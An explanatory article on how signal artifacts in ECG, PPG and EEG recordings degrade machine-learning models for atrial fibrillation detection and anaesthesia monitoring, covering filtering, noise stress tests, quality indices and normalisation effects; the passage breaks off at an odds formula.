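# Poor signal quality in clinical monitoring: how it degrades machine-learning models, and whether quality indices can filter it out

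## Heart and pulse recordings, the models that read them, and what signal quality means

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is an optical recording of the blood pulse, such as a pulse oximeter makes at the fingertip or a smartwatch at the wrist. Hospitals record both continuously at the bedside, and outpatients wear portable recorders for days, which produces far more signal than clinicians can review. Machine-learning models therefore do much of the initial analysis, estimating heart rate, searching for abnormal rhythms and raising alarms. Movement, muscle activity, loose sensors and mains electricity distort the recordings. Engineers call these distortions artifacts, a term for any part of a recording that does not come from the physiological process being measured. Signal quality is, loosely,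 the degree to which a recording remains usable despite its artifacts.

### One heartbeat and one pulse

A normal heartbeat starts in the atria, the heart's two upper chambers, and spreads to the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump the blood out. On an ECG, the activation of the atria appears as a low bump called the P wave. The activation of the ventricles follows as the QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike whose highest point is the R peak. The ventricles' electrical recovery then appears as a broader hump called the T wave. The time between two successive R peaks is the RR interval, which lasts 0.8 seconds at a steady 75 beats per minute.

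Calculating heart rate requires only the R peaks, because 60 divided by the RR interval in seconds gives beats per minute. Detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, requires a finer measurement, of shifts in the ST segment, the stretch of trace between the QRS complex and the T wave. PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing*, a guide from an archive of public physiological recordings, warns that noise can make this measurement inaccurate even where it is reliable on a clean trace.

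Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a common arrhythmia and a major risk factor for stroke. In AF, disorganised impulses replace the single coordinated activation of the atria, so the P wave disappears from the ECG and the time between ventricular beats (the RR interval) becomes irregular. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* that noise or the fibrillation itself often makes it hard to tell whether P waves are present, so detection algorithms rely mainly on irregular RR intervals.

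*Photoplethysmogram Analysis and Applications* (Park, Seok and colleagues, 2022) describes a PPG sensor as a light-emitting diode paired with a photodetector. The two parts sit on opposite sides of a finger or earlobe, or side by side on the wrist, where the detector receives only scattered light and the signal tends to be weaker. Blood absorbs light, so less light reaches the detector with each heartbeat, and the device inverts the trace so that more blood produces a higher curve. Each pulse rises from its onset to the systolic peak, falls to a small dip called the dicrotic notch, rises slightly to a diastolic peak and falls to the next onset. This pulsatile part is added to a steady component that depends on tissue, resting blood volume and ambient light. The interval between pulses can substitute for the RR interval, since the two agree well at rest, though they can diverge during exercise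 or mental stress. A PPG has no counterpart to the P wave, so a model that detects AF from a PPG has to use the timing and shape of the pulses.

### From sensor to decision

Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a typical processing chain for AF detection in *FOUND-AF*. They took a single lead, which is one electrical view of the heart, and applied a band-pass filter that keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 30 Hz to weaken slow drift and fast noise. A second filter at 50 Hz suppressed the remaining mains interference. They cut the trace into 10-second windows, each starting 5 seconds after the one before, and normalised the signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts patients with tall and small QRS complexes on a similar scale. At 250 samples per second, each window contains 2,500 numbers. A neural network already trained on a large ECG collection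 condensed each window into a fixed-length summary, and a simpler classifier used the summary to label the window as AF or normal.

Window length varies, but *An Experimental Study of Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* (Vektarytė, Juškevičius and Bernatavičienė, 2026) reports that 10 and 30 seconds are the most common choices for AF, because a routine clinical ECG lasts 10 seconds and earlier European guidelines required an episode to last at least 30. A bedside monitor may use a label to sound an alarm within seconds, while the software behind a Holter monitor, a portable recorder worn for a day or longer, combines thousands of labels into a report.

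Artifacts can survive every step of this chain. A frequency filter removes only noise outside the heart signal's range, and muscle noise overlaps with that range. Normalisation can spread the damage, since one large spike inflates the standard deviation and so shrinks every heartbeat normalised with it.

Models also differ in their input, and the older kind uses measured features. Software first locates the R peaks, often with an algorithm derived from the one Jiapu Pan and Willis Tompkins published in 1985. Their algorithm filters the trace to the band where the QRS complex dominates, computes its slope, squares the result so that steep spikes stand out, averages over about 150 milliseconds and marks the peaks that exceed an adaptive threshold. The software then computes statistics of irregularity from the RR intervals, such as their standard deviation divided by their mean, and a classifier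 bases its decision on them. This method takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but every later step depends on the peak detector. If the true intervals are all 0.8 seconds, one false peak can split an interval into 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, making a steady rhythm look irregular. The best set of features can also change with signal quality, as *Benchmarking Feature-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection Under Varying Signal Quality* reports that features chosen on good segments do not consistently keep their rank as noise rises.

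Most current AF research uses neural networks that read the raw waveform, usually after light filtering. Convolutional layers learn local shapes, and recurrent or transformer layers relate one beat to the next across the window. Such a network can use P waves and QRS shape as well as timing, and it has no separate peak detector to fail. Noise still affects it, but less visibly. Vektarytė and colleagues explain that noise can shift the network's internal representation of a window away from anything it learned on clean signals, which makes its classifications worse.

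Some systems combine the two designs. Nakano, Okayama and colleagues (2026), in *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening*, recorded 117 patients in Osaka with electrodes built into shirts and belts, and fed a neural network images of the RR intervals instead of the waveform. They reasoned that contamination might affect the rhythm less than it affects the waveform's shape. Yet in stretches a cardiologist had labelled as noise, their peak detector could produce too many peaks, too few, or an erratic mixture. They gave the network "noise" as a third class, alongside AF and non-AF.

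### How to score a model

Suppose a model labels 1,000 windows, of which 100 truly show AF.

| | Model reports AF | Model reports no AF |
|---|---|---|
| AF present (100 windows) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| AF absent (900 windows) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true AF windows that the model detects: 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of AF-free windows that it correctly labels as AF-free: 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of its AF reports that are correct: 90 of 135, or 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), here 0.77. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 for "no AF" is 0.97, so the macro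 F1 is 0.87. Accuracy is the share of all windows labelled correctly, here 94.5%. This makes the model look better than it is, since a program that never reported AF would reach 90%.

Precision also depends on how common the condition is. If only 100 of 10,000 windows contained AF, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 90 true reports and 495 false ones, and precision would drop to 15%. Anything that changes the mix of windows, including a quality filter, can therefore change precision even if the model stays the same.

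Models now score highly on readable recordings. ECGFounder, the best network that Taleshinosrati and colleagues tested, reached F1 scores between 92.8% and 99.5% for atrial fibrillation on four public databases. Before scoring, the team excluded windows annotated as noisy, and in the database with the lowest score they dropped an entire class of noisy recordings. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the network performs on poor-quality recordings.

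### Measuring noise in decibels

The usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

A lower SNR means a noisier recording. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the ratio of noise amplitude to signal amplitude is 10^(−SNR/20).

| SNR (dB) | Signal power / noise power | Noise amplitude / signal amplitude |
|---|---|---|
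| 24 | 251 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 63 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −6 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Li and colleagues treat 10 dB as a realistic reference level for ECGs from people who are moving around, following earlier work that put average muscle noise near that value.

The formula doesn't specify how to measure the power of an ECG. At 120 beats per minute, a window contains twice as many QRS complexes as at 60, so its average power is higher, although each complex is no easier to find. PhysioNet's *nst*, a program that adds noise to clean recordings, avoids this problem by calculating signal power as the square of the typical peak-to-peak height of the QRS complex, divided by 8. For a QRS complex 1 millivolt tall, 0 dB then means noise with a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.35 millivolts, and 10 dB means about 0.11. Other researchers compute power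 over the whole segment, as *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) does for each lead. Vektarytė and colleagues scale the noise so that its range is between 0.2 and 2 times that of the ECG, instead of using decibels. Because 10 dB can mean different amounts of noise in different experiments, comparisons across papers are rough.

### The noise stress test

When a model fails on an ordinary noisy recording, nobody can tell whether the noise caused the failure or the model would have failed on that patient anyway. In 1984 George Moody and two colleagues proposed solving this by running the model on a clean ECG, adding a measured amount of recorded noise, and running it again. The difference between the two results is the effect of the noise. Repeating the test at several noise levels shows the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which the model still performs acceptably.

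The noise for many such experiments comes from PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*. Its makers recorded physically active volunteers, placing standard electrodes on their limbs in positions where the heart's signal was not visible, and assembled three half-hour records. One contains mainly baseline wander (slow drift of the trace), one mainly muscle noise, and one mainly electrode motion artifact, the abrupt distortion caused when an electrode shifts on the skin. Electrode motion artifact is generally the most troublesome because it can mimic an extra heartbeat and simple filters do not remove it.

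The database also includes 12 noisy ECGs at the six levels from 24 to −6 dB. Each begins with five clean minutes and then alternates two noisy minutes with two clean ones, so users can also measure how quickly a program recovers from noise. The correct beat labels come from the clean originals, so they stay valid even where noise makes the trace unreadable. Moody (1992) had to store the files at the two noisiest levels in a wider number format because the sum of heartbeat and noise sometimes overflowed 12 bits.

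All 12 noisy ECGs derive from two clean recordings, and all 12 contain the electrode motion record. Researchers now usually mix their own noisy ECGs. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026), for example, adds five types of artifact, at five levels from 0 to 20 dB, to 10-second windows from eight held-out ECG records. It uses 20 windows for each combination of record, artifact type and level, for a total of 4,000 test cases. This practice has increased the variety of hearts, but the recorded noise still comes from the same 90 minutes.

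Critics of the method object that not all noise is additive, and that the recorded noise may differ from the noise found in clinics. PhysioNet calls these points "formally irrefutable" but replies that most of the troublesome noise is additive in practice, and that the recorded noise closely matches the noise in standard ambulatory ECGs. This defence is reasonable for electrodes of the type used in the database, but weaker for a dry electrode in a shirt, which can lose contact with the skin altogether. It does not apply to a PPG, whose artifacts are optical.

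### Usable for what?

In a noise stress test, the experimenter knows the SNR. A real noisy recording usually has no clean reference, as *TrustFlow-ECG* points out, so nobody can compute its SNR directly. A signal quality index (SQI) is a substitute, a number computed from the recording alone that estimates how usable it is. The software package *vital_sqi* (Le, Ho and colleagues, 2022) offers more than 70 SQIs for ECG and PPG. In its workflow, which is typical, the user filters the signal, cuts it into segments (the paper recommends 30 seconds), scores each segment, and accepts or rejects it by threshold. A rule that withholds low-scoring segments from a model is a quality filter, and the share of segments that pass is its coverage.

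Whether a recording is usable depends on its purpose. Haidamous and Hoog Antink (2026), in *Task- and Metric-Specific Signal Quality Indices for Medical Time Series*, observe that a trace well suited to finding R peaks may be useless for classifying AF, and that the same trace may be adequate under a lenient performance metric but not under a strict one. For example, a window in which muscle noise hides the P waves but not the QRS complexes is good enough for measuring heart rate but doubtful for detecting AF.

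The practical questions are how much noise harms a model's output and whether a quality filter repairs that harm. The answer to the second depends on whether one counts all the windows or only those the filter keeps. Suppose a filter withholds 200 of the 1,000 windows in the example above, including 30 with AF, and that the model had missed 8 of those 30. The model finds 68 of the 70 AF windows that remain, so its measured sensitivity rises from 90% to 97%. But it now reports only 68 of the original 100 AF windows, down from 90.

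Whether noisy data can acceptably be excluded depends on the task. PhysioNet accepts that for some measurements it is enough to recognise noise and mark the result as unreliable. It advises against excluding noisy stretches when detecting transient ischaemia, because physical activity tends to cause both ischaemia and noise, and a detector that skips those stretches is likely to miss the periods when ischaemia is more common.

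## How each artifact enters the recording and changes the model's decision

Most processing chains begin with a frequency filter, so an artifact's frequency largely determines whether it reaches the model. A steady ECG, like any repeating signal, is a sum of sine waves, called harmonics, at whole-number multiples of the heart rate. Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues (2012), in *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography*, decomposed the ECG of a patient with a heart rate of 55 beats per minute. The lowest harmonic was at 0.9 Hz, and the first 30, up to 27 Hz, reproduced the trace with only small errors in the height of the QRS complex. Any frequency filter that weakens noise in this range also weakens the ECG.

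| Part of the recording | Frequencies that hold most of its power |
|---|---|
| Baseline wander | Below 0.5 Hz, higher during movement |
| P waves and T waves | Below 5 Hz |
| Electrode motion artifact | Below 5 Hz |
| QRS complex | 5 to 15 Hz |
| Muscle noise | From 10 or 20 Hz to well above 200 Hz |
| Powerline interference | 50 or 60 Hz and multiples |

### Baseline wander

Baseline wander starts where the electrode touches the skin and a chemical reaction produces a steady voltage. Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues put this voltage at up to 200 millivolts, while the heart's signal measures 3 or 4, so a small change in the contact can move the whole trace. Breathing also changes the chest's volume and electrical resistance, producing a slow wave at 0.25 Hz when the patient takes 15 breaths a minute. Sweat and changes of posture add less regular drifts.

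The usual remedy is a high-pass filter, which weakens everything below a chosen cut-off frequency. When the heart beats steadily at 40 beats a minute or more, the ECG has no component below 0.67 Hz, so the cut-off can fit between the frequencies of breathing and the heartbeat. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.67 Hz. *ECG2Gene* (2026), whose model estimates inherited tumour risk from an ECG, uses 1 Hz, which also weakens the lowest-frequency component of the ECG when the heart beats fewer than 60 times a minute.

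Movement produces faster drift that a high-pass filter cannot cleanly remove. Drift at 0.8 Hz already overlaps with the resting heart rate, as Lenis, Pilia and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of Baseline Wander Removal Techniques considering the Preservation of ST Changes*. At 3 Hz, it would overlap with the T wave and the ST segment, and they think a diagnosis would probably be impossible. Drift can also be very strong. Gregg, An and colleagues (2023)LOOKED at more than 5,300 ECGs from ambulance crews in *An Efficient Linear Phase High-pass Filter for ECG* and found at least ten times as much power below 1 Hz as just above it.

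Even strong baseline drift seldom hides an R peak, so heart rate and RR intervals usually remain accurate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework*, left baseline wander out of their simulated noise on the grounds that it does not affect the shape of the ECG. That is reasonable for finding beats but not for reading the ST segment. An ST elevation above 0.1 millivolts in two neighbouring leads, together with prolonged chest pain, is a classic reason to reopen a blocked artery urgently. Drift of that size within a beat can produce a false elevation or cancel a real depression.

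### How a filter can create or hide a sign of ischaemia

The filter that removes the drift can cause the same error. Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues recorded ECGs from 45 patients without symptoms, using high-pass cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.5 Hz, both in real time and after computer processing. With the 0.5 Hz filter in real time, 42 of the 45 showed clinically significant ST elevations or depressions. In the tracings with the largest deviation, the shift averaged 3 millimetres on paper, or 0.3 millivolts at the usual scale. The other settings produced no such changes.

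The filter did this mainly by changing the timing of the harmonics, since it hardly weakened them. A simple high-pass filter moves each harmonic forward in time, and it moves the slow ones furthest. For a first-order filter with cut-off frequency f_c, the shift at frequency f is:

phase shift = arctan(f_c / f)

With a 0.5 Hz cut-off, the filter shifts the harmonic at 0.9 Hz by 29 degrees (90 milliseconds) and the next one, at 1.8 Hz, by 16 degrees (24 milliseconds). The harmonics no longer line up, and their sum bends where the ST segment should be flat. It bends down after a mainly upright QRS complex and up after a mainly downward one, as it did in the patients' ECGs. A 0.05 Hz cut-off shifts the 0.9 Hz harmonic by only 3 degrees.

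Software can cancel these shifts by running the filter forwards over a stored recording and then backwards. A live monitor cannot do this, because the backward pass needs data that have not been recorded yet. Gregg and colleagues designed a filter for live use that delays all harmonics equally, but it adds a lag of one to two seconds. The American Heart Association's 1990 guidance, quoted in *Comparison of Motion Artefact Reduction Methods*, sets the cut-off at 0.05 Hz for routine filters but allows up to 0.67 Hz for digital filters with no phase distortion. In *The first-order high-pass filter influences the automatic measurements of the electrocardiogram*, Isaksen, Leber and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered ECGs from 1,248 patients and found that even a 0.05 Hz filter altered the ST segment, in proportion to the area under the QRS complex.

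Even a filter without phase distortion can hide ischaemia, because a real ST depression contains slow components and removing them flattens it. Lenis and colleagues measured this error by simulation, since a real recording with drift has no clean original for comparison. They modelled 765 combinations of torso and ischaemic region, computed 12 leads for each, and added 100 random drifts at each of six noise levels, producing 5.5 million signals. They then compared the ST level before adding drift with the level after filtering.

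| Treatment of the drift | Spread of the ST error (middle half of cases, mV) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 0.280 |
| Moving median, subtracted | 0.097 |
| Spline through the points before each QRS complex, subtracted | 0.063 |
| 0.5 Hz high-pass filter, run forwards and backwards | 0.060 |
| Wavelet method that deletes the slowest components | 0.042 |

Every method was much better than leaving the drift in place. But in some patients and leads a depression of 0.05 millivolts counts as abnormal, and even the best method left errors close to that size. The team had also tuned the filters to its own artificial drift, so the errors on real recordings are probably larger. The team did not count how many cases of ischaemia a doctor or a model would have missed.

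These side effects matter less for a neural network that always receives the same filtering, since it can learn what an ischaemic ST segment looks like after the distortion. The danger arises when the filter changes between training and use, for example when a hospital buys monitors with a different real-time setting. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes software that applies a 1 Hz high-pass filter only when the energy below 1 Hz is at least ten times the energy between 1 and 30 Hz. This avoids distorting clean ST segments, but the model then receives a mixture of filtered and unfiltered traces.

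### Powerline interference

Mains cables and the patient's body act like the two plates of a capacitor, so a small alternating current reaches the electrodes without direct contact. In *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices*, Rahman, Karmakar and colleagues (2022) add poor grounding and cable loops as causes. The interference appears as a fine, regular ripple at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country.

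A notch filter removes most mains interference by cutting a narrow band around the mains frequency, and it loses little of the ECG because little of the signal lies in that band. A fixed notch becomes less effective if the mains frequency varies, and it leaves the harmonics at 100 or 120 Hz and above. *Evaluation of Real-Time Preprocessing Methods in AI-Based ECG Signal Analysis* (Freudenberg, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive notch filter, which follows the variation by continually updating its coefficients. Many pipelines also apply a low-pass filter at 30 or 40 Hz, which weakens both the mains ripple and its harmonics.

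If the ripple stays in the recording, it can hide a P wave, which is often only 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts tall. It can also be as steep as a QRS complex. A 50 Hz ripple with an amplitude of 0.1 millivolts rises at up to 31 millivolts per second (2π × 50 × 0.1), while a QRS complex that climbs 1 millivolt in 40 milliseconds averages 25. A peak detector that relied only on steep slopes would therefore report beats in the ripple, which is one reason the Pan-Tompkins algorithm filters the trace before computing its slope.

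Removing everything above 40 Hz can also remove diagnostic detail. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical pathway activates part of the ventricles early and gives the QRS complex a slurred start called the delta wave. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) used a 0.5 to 40 Hz filter and acknowledged that it discards some of the delta wave's sharpest detail. A wider band would have let in more muscle noise and mains interference, and one of the study's two ECG collections contained about 2.6 times as much mains power as the other.

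Those two collections could still be told apart after filtering. A classifier that identified which collection a recording came from had an area under the curve of 0.949 on the unfiltered signals and about 0.90 on the filtered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A diagnostic model can therefore pick up differences between recording sites even when the ripple is no longer visible.

### Muscle noise

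Skeletal muscles produce electrical signals when they contract, and ECG electrodes record these along with the heart's. Patients can often reduce this muscle noise by lying still, but not while shivering or receiving chest compressions. Hu and colleagues report that muscle noise typically has about 10% of the ECG's amplitude and lies mainly between 20 Hz and 10 kHz. *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning* gives a range of 10 to 230 Hz, and Vektarytė and colleagues treat the noise as covering the ECG's entire spectrum. By all three estimates, part of the noise falls within the QRS complex's frequency band.

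A low-pass filter therefore removes only the higher frequencies of muscle noise, and the cut-off is a compromise. *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning* explains that a 40 Hz cut-off suppresses high-frequency noise well but raises the J point, where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins. This makes the start of the ST segment harder to locate. A 150 Hz cut-off avoids this problem but leaves much more noise.

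If a QRS complex is 1 millivolt tall, noise at 10% of its amplitude is about 0.1 millivolts, which is too small to hide an R peak but about as large as a small P wave. When this noise hides the P waves of a normal rhythm and makes the baseline uneven, the recording resembles AF, and a network that uses P waves may classify it as AF even though the RR intervals are regular.

### Electrode motion artifact

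*Biometric Recognition*, a review of ways to record the ECG, explains that movement changes both an electrode's position and the concentration of chemicals beneath it. Either change alters the contact voltage, which can be far larger than the heartbeat's, so even a small relative change distorts the trace substantially. Sweat worsens this by loosening the electrode and raising the resistance of the contact. Hu and colleagues describe the result as a sudden shift that is larger than the whole ECG and lasts 300 to 500 milliseconds, which is about as long as a heartbeat's QRS complex and T wave together.

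No cut-off frequency separates motion artifacts from the heartbeat. According to *Low Resource Complexity R-peak Detection Based on Triangle Template Matching*, they have most of their power below 5 Hz, as do P waves and T waves. An R-peak detector can discard that band because most of the QRS complex's power lies above it, but a network that needs P waves cannot. *ECG signal quality in intermittent long-term dry electrode recordings* reports an experiment with deliberately produced motion, in which the band from 0.05 to 40 Hz contained 98% of the recorded power and raising the lower limit to 0.5 Hz left 70%. The experimenters chose the narrower band because it kept most of both the ECG and the motion artifact, so an ordinary high-pass filter would pass most of the artifact on to a model.

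Removing frequencies below 5 Hz does not fully protect a peak detector, because the sharp edges of an abrupt shift in the signal contain higher frequencies. When the detector mistakes an edge for an R peak, every later measurement of the rhythm includes a false beat. In a comparison that Freudenberg and colleagues cite, the Pan-Tompkins algorithm detected beats with more than 99% accuracy on good recordings and 74.49% on poor ones.

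### Motion artifact in a PPG

In a PPG, motion changes the light that reaches the detector. The sensor slides or lifts, room light leaks in underneath, and pressure moves blood and tissue under the skin. These movements often repeat at about the same rate as the pulse. Someone who takes 110 steps a minute can produce an oscillation at 1.8 Hz, the same frequency as a pulse of 110 beats per minute. Firoozabadi and Babaeizadeh describe the overlap between motion and pulse as significant, and built a noise stress test for PPG from segments of real motion artifact.

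A band-pass filter removes slow drift and fast electrical noise but keeps the artifact from footsteps. Many devices therefore also contain an accelerometer, and software can subtract the part of the PPG that follows the measured movement. This works best if both sensors move together. *PreEpiSeizures*, a study of wearable recorders in people with epilepsy, warns that an accelerometer on the wrist may miss the motion that disturbs a PPG at the finger.

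The artifact corrupts the timing and shape of the pulses, the only information a PPG provides for detecting AF. Irregular hand movements can add or hide pulses and make a steady rhythm look irregular. Regular steps can make an irregular pulse look steady if the software tracks the steps instead. *Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse* describes a smartwatch study in which participants made movements intended to disturb the signal, and the software classified 88% of the 30-second segments as corrupted. The percentage should be lower during ordinary wear, especially sleep.

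### How false beats imitate atrial fibrillation

In *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections in Screening*, Halvaei, Svennberg and colleagues (2021) identify short bursts of noise as the main source of false QRS detections in 30-second handheld ECGs. They used a simple AF detector on recordings from StrokeStop, a Swedish screening study. The detector compares every pair among a few successive RR intervals and counts the pairs that differ by more than a set percentage of the median interval. If enough pairs differ, it classifies the window as irregular, so false beats can lead to a false AF diagnosis.

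Suppose the heart beats steadily every 800 milliseconds, the window holds four intervals, and the tolerance is 7%. Noise then either adds one false beat 300 milliseconds after a real one or hides one real beat.

| | RR intervals (ms) | Median (ms) | 7% of the median (ms) | Pairs that differ by more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signal | 800, 800, 800, 800 | 800 | 56 | 0 of 6 |
| One false beat | 800, 300, 500, 800 | 650 | 45.5 | 5 of 6 |
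| One missed beat | 800, 1600, 800, 800 | 800 | 56 | 3 of 6 |

After one false beat, only the two 800-millisecond intervals still match. The false beat does more harm than the missed beat because it creates two wrong intervals instead of one.

In a longer window, one false beat affects a smaller share of the interval pairs. When Halvaei and colleagues left false beats in, they used the 7% tolerance with windows of eight intervals. One false beat then makes 13 of the 28 pairs differ, which is too few to call the window irregular, but three at different points can make 27 differ. For windows of four intervals, they used a stricter tolerance of 4% and required about two thirds of the pairs to differ. One false beat is more than enough to reach that threshold, and they used these settings only after adding a step to remove suspected false beats.

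The detector reports AF if at least a third of the windows in the recording are irregular. At 75 beats per minute, a clean 30-second ECG has about 37 intervals. With the four-interval settings and no removal step, each well-separated false beat makes three windows irregular. Four false beats produce 12 irregular windows out of 38, just short of a third. A fifth false beat raises the total to 15 out of 39, and the detector reports AF in a person whose heartbeat is regular. The same five false beats raise a heart rate calculated by counting beats from 75 to 85 beats per minute, which is wrong but unremarkable.

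Some manufacturers guard against this error by requiring a cleaner signal for irregular rhythms than for regular ones. The PPG software in *Fully Automated Photoplethysmography-Based Wearable Atrial Fibrillation Screening in a Hospital Setting* accepts a regular minute with up to 18 seconds of noise, but rejects an irregular minute with more than 3. It therefore discards a minute of true AF with 4 seconds of noise but keeps an equally noisy minute of normal rhythm.

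### How noise hides atrial fibrillation

A network that reads the raw waveform can miss real atrial fibrillation (AF) because one of its two main signs, the absence of P waves, is faint and easily disturbed by noise. Electrode motion artifact has most of its power in the same frequency band as P waves, so it can add a small rounded bump where an AF recording should have none, and the network may classify the bump as a P wave. If noise also blurs some of the QRS complexes, the other main sign, their irregular spacing, becomes harder to extract.

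P waves are hard to read during movement even with good electrodes. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Textile Electrodes for Wearable Biopotential Signal Monitoring* describes a comparison of standard silver/silver-chloride electrodes with silver-yarn electrodes. The two gave comparable signals at rest. During movement both got worse, neither did better, and P waves were difficult to distinguish with both.

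Noise can make a model miss a diagnosis just by pushing its score below the decision threshold. Suppose a network reports AF when the score is above 0.5, and it gives a clean AF window 0.8. If noise lowers the score to 0.4, the software labels the window as normal without warning. Noise could also raise the score of a normal window. Whether the score rises or falls depends on the network, its training data and the type of noise. In 2021, Venton and Aston found in *Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise* that noise from moving volunteers harmed a network trained on clean ECGs much more than noise from hospital recordings did. Vektarytė and colleagues found in 2026 that noise still substantially degrades newer networks for AF.

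The direction of the error depends on the type of model. In a detector based on RR intervals, false beats mainly cause false AF detections rather than missed AF, because real AF is already irregular and extra beats seldom make it regular. A network that reads the waveform can make either error.

### How one spike shrinks every beat

How far a spike shrinks the other beats in its window depends on the method of normalisation. *ECG2Gene* uses the common z-score, which divides by the standard deviation after subtracting the mean. Albaba, Simões-Capela and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the signal quality of electrocardiograms from varied acquisition sources*, used min-max normalisation instead, which maps the lowest sample in each 10-second segment to 0 and the highest to 1:

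normalised value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a 10-second ECG window of 2,500 samples has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts. Its R peaks rise 1 millivolt above the baseline, its P waves rise 0.1 millivolts, and its lowest point is 0.2 millivolts below the baseline. An artifact 5 millivolts tall then appears in the window, lasting either a single sample or 0.4 seconds.

| | Clean window | Artifact of one sample | Artifact of 0.4 seconds |
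|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (mV) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| R peak height after z-score | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| P wave height after z-score | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Range, lowest to highest (mV) | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| R peak height after min-max | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| P wave height after min-max | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The longer artifact occupies only 4% of the window, but z-score normalisation then shrinks every heartbeat to a fifth of its usual height. Min-max normalisation is more sensitive to artifacts because it depends only on the window's minimum and maximum, so one extreme sample shrinks the beats as much as a longer artifact of the same height. The beats keep their shape and timing, so a person could enlarge the trace and read it. But a network trained on R peaks about 5 units tall now receives peaks of 1 unit, and the P waves may be too small to affect its output.

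The z-score can also cause the opposite problem. If an electrode comes off and the lead records only 0.01 millivolts of electrical noise, dividing by that small standard deviation makes the noise vary as much as a real ECG. *ECG2Gene* makes an exception only for leads with a standard deviation below 0.00000001, which covers little more than a perfectly flat line.

Designers can limit the damage by capping extreme values before they normalise the signal. *Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning* compared three preprocessing schemes for exercise-test ECGs, one of which included this step. Capping restores the scale of the other beats but cannot recover a beat obscured by the artifact. Designers can also keep the signal in millivolts, as *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* does, so that the heartbeats keep their usual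 size even though a large artifact stays large.

### Muscle activity in a depth-of-anaesthesia index

The same problem arises in brain recordings. During an operation, anaesthetists often monitor the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a device computes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the forehead. Higher values suggest that the patient is closer to waking, and the usual target during general anaesthesia is 40 to 60. The electrodes also pick up electrical activity from the facial muscles beneath them, which overlaps in frequency with the fast brain waves typical of wakefulness. This muscle activity can therefore raise the index of a deeply unconscious patient, and the anaesthetist may respond by giving more of the drug.

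*Comparative analysis of the effect of electromyogram to bispectral index* reports a randomised controlled trial of the anaesthetics propofol and remimazolam. The mean bispectral index (BIS) during the operation was 59.73 with propofol and 69.79 with remimazolam, and the muscle signal was also stronger with remimazolam. The 10-point gap is consistent with muscle activity inflating the index, but the drugs also act differently on the brain, so the EEG itself may account for some or all of the difference.

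The randomised trial in *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index* isolated the effect of muscle activity by reversing a muscle relaxant during general anaesthesia while keeping the anaesthetic constant. Four minutes later, the muscle signal had risen significantly, but the BIS had not changed. Muscle activity did affect the BIS when patients were awake or sedated. The size of the error therefore seems to depend on the patient's state, so a correction that works under light sedation could be wrong under deep anaesthesia.

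A rise in the BIS that follows muscle activity may reflect real arousal rather than an artifact. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*, randomised 65 patients under steady desflurane anaesthesia to one of three drugs that reverse muscle relaxants. They explained that the index could rise either because the muscle signal contaminates the EEG or because the recovering muscles send nerve signals that rouse the brain. In the second case, the index is correct, and filtering out the rise would hide the fact that the patient is waking up.

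The ambiguity is hardest to handle when the anaesthetist has to act quickly. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* concerns a muscle relaxant that makes the muscles twitch before they go limp. The clinicians had noticed that the BIS jumped after the twitching, just as they were about to insert the breathing tube. They feared that colleagues might respond by delaying the tube or giving more anaesthetic to a patient who did not need it. Monitors usually show the muscle signal separately, so an anaesthetist can check whether it rose at the same moment, but this check alone cannot establish whether the patient is waking.

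## What a model learns from noisy training data

Artifacts affect a model during training as well as in use. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers better match the labels on the training recordings. Any feature of a recording that helps predict the labels can become part of the decision rule, even if it comes from an artifact rather than the heart.

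How much an artifact helps depends on how often it appears with and without the disease:

odds of disease, given the artifact = overall odds of disease × (share of diseased recordings with the artifact / share of other recordings with the artifact)
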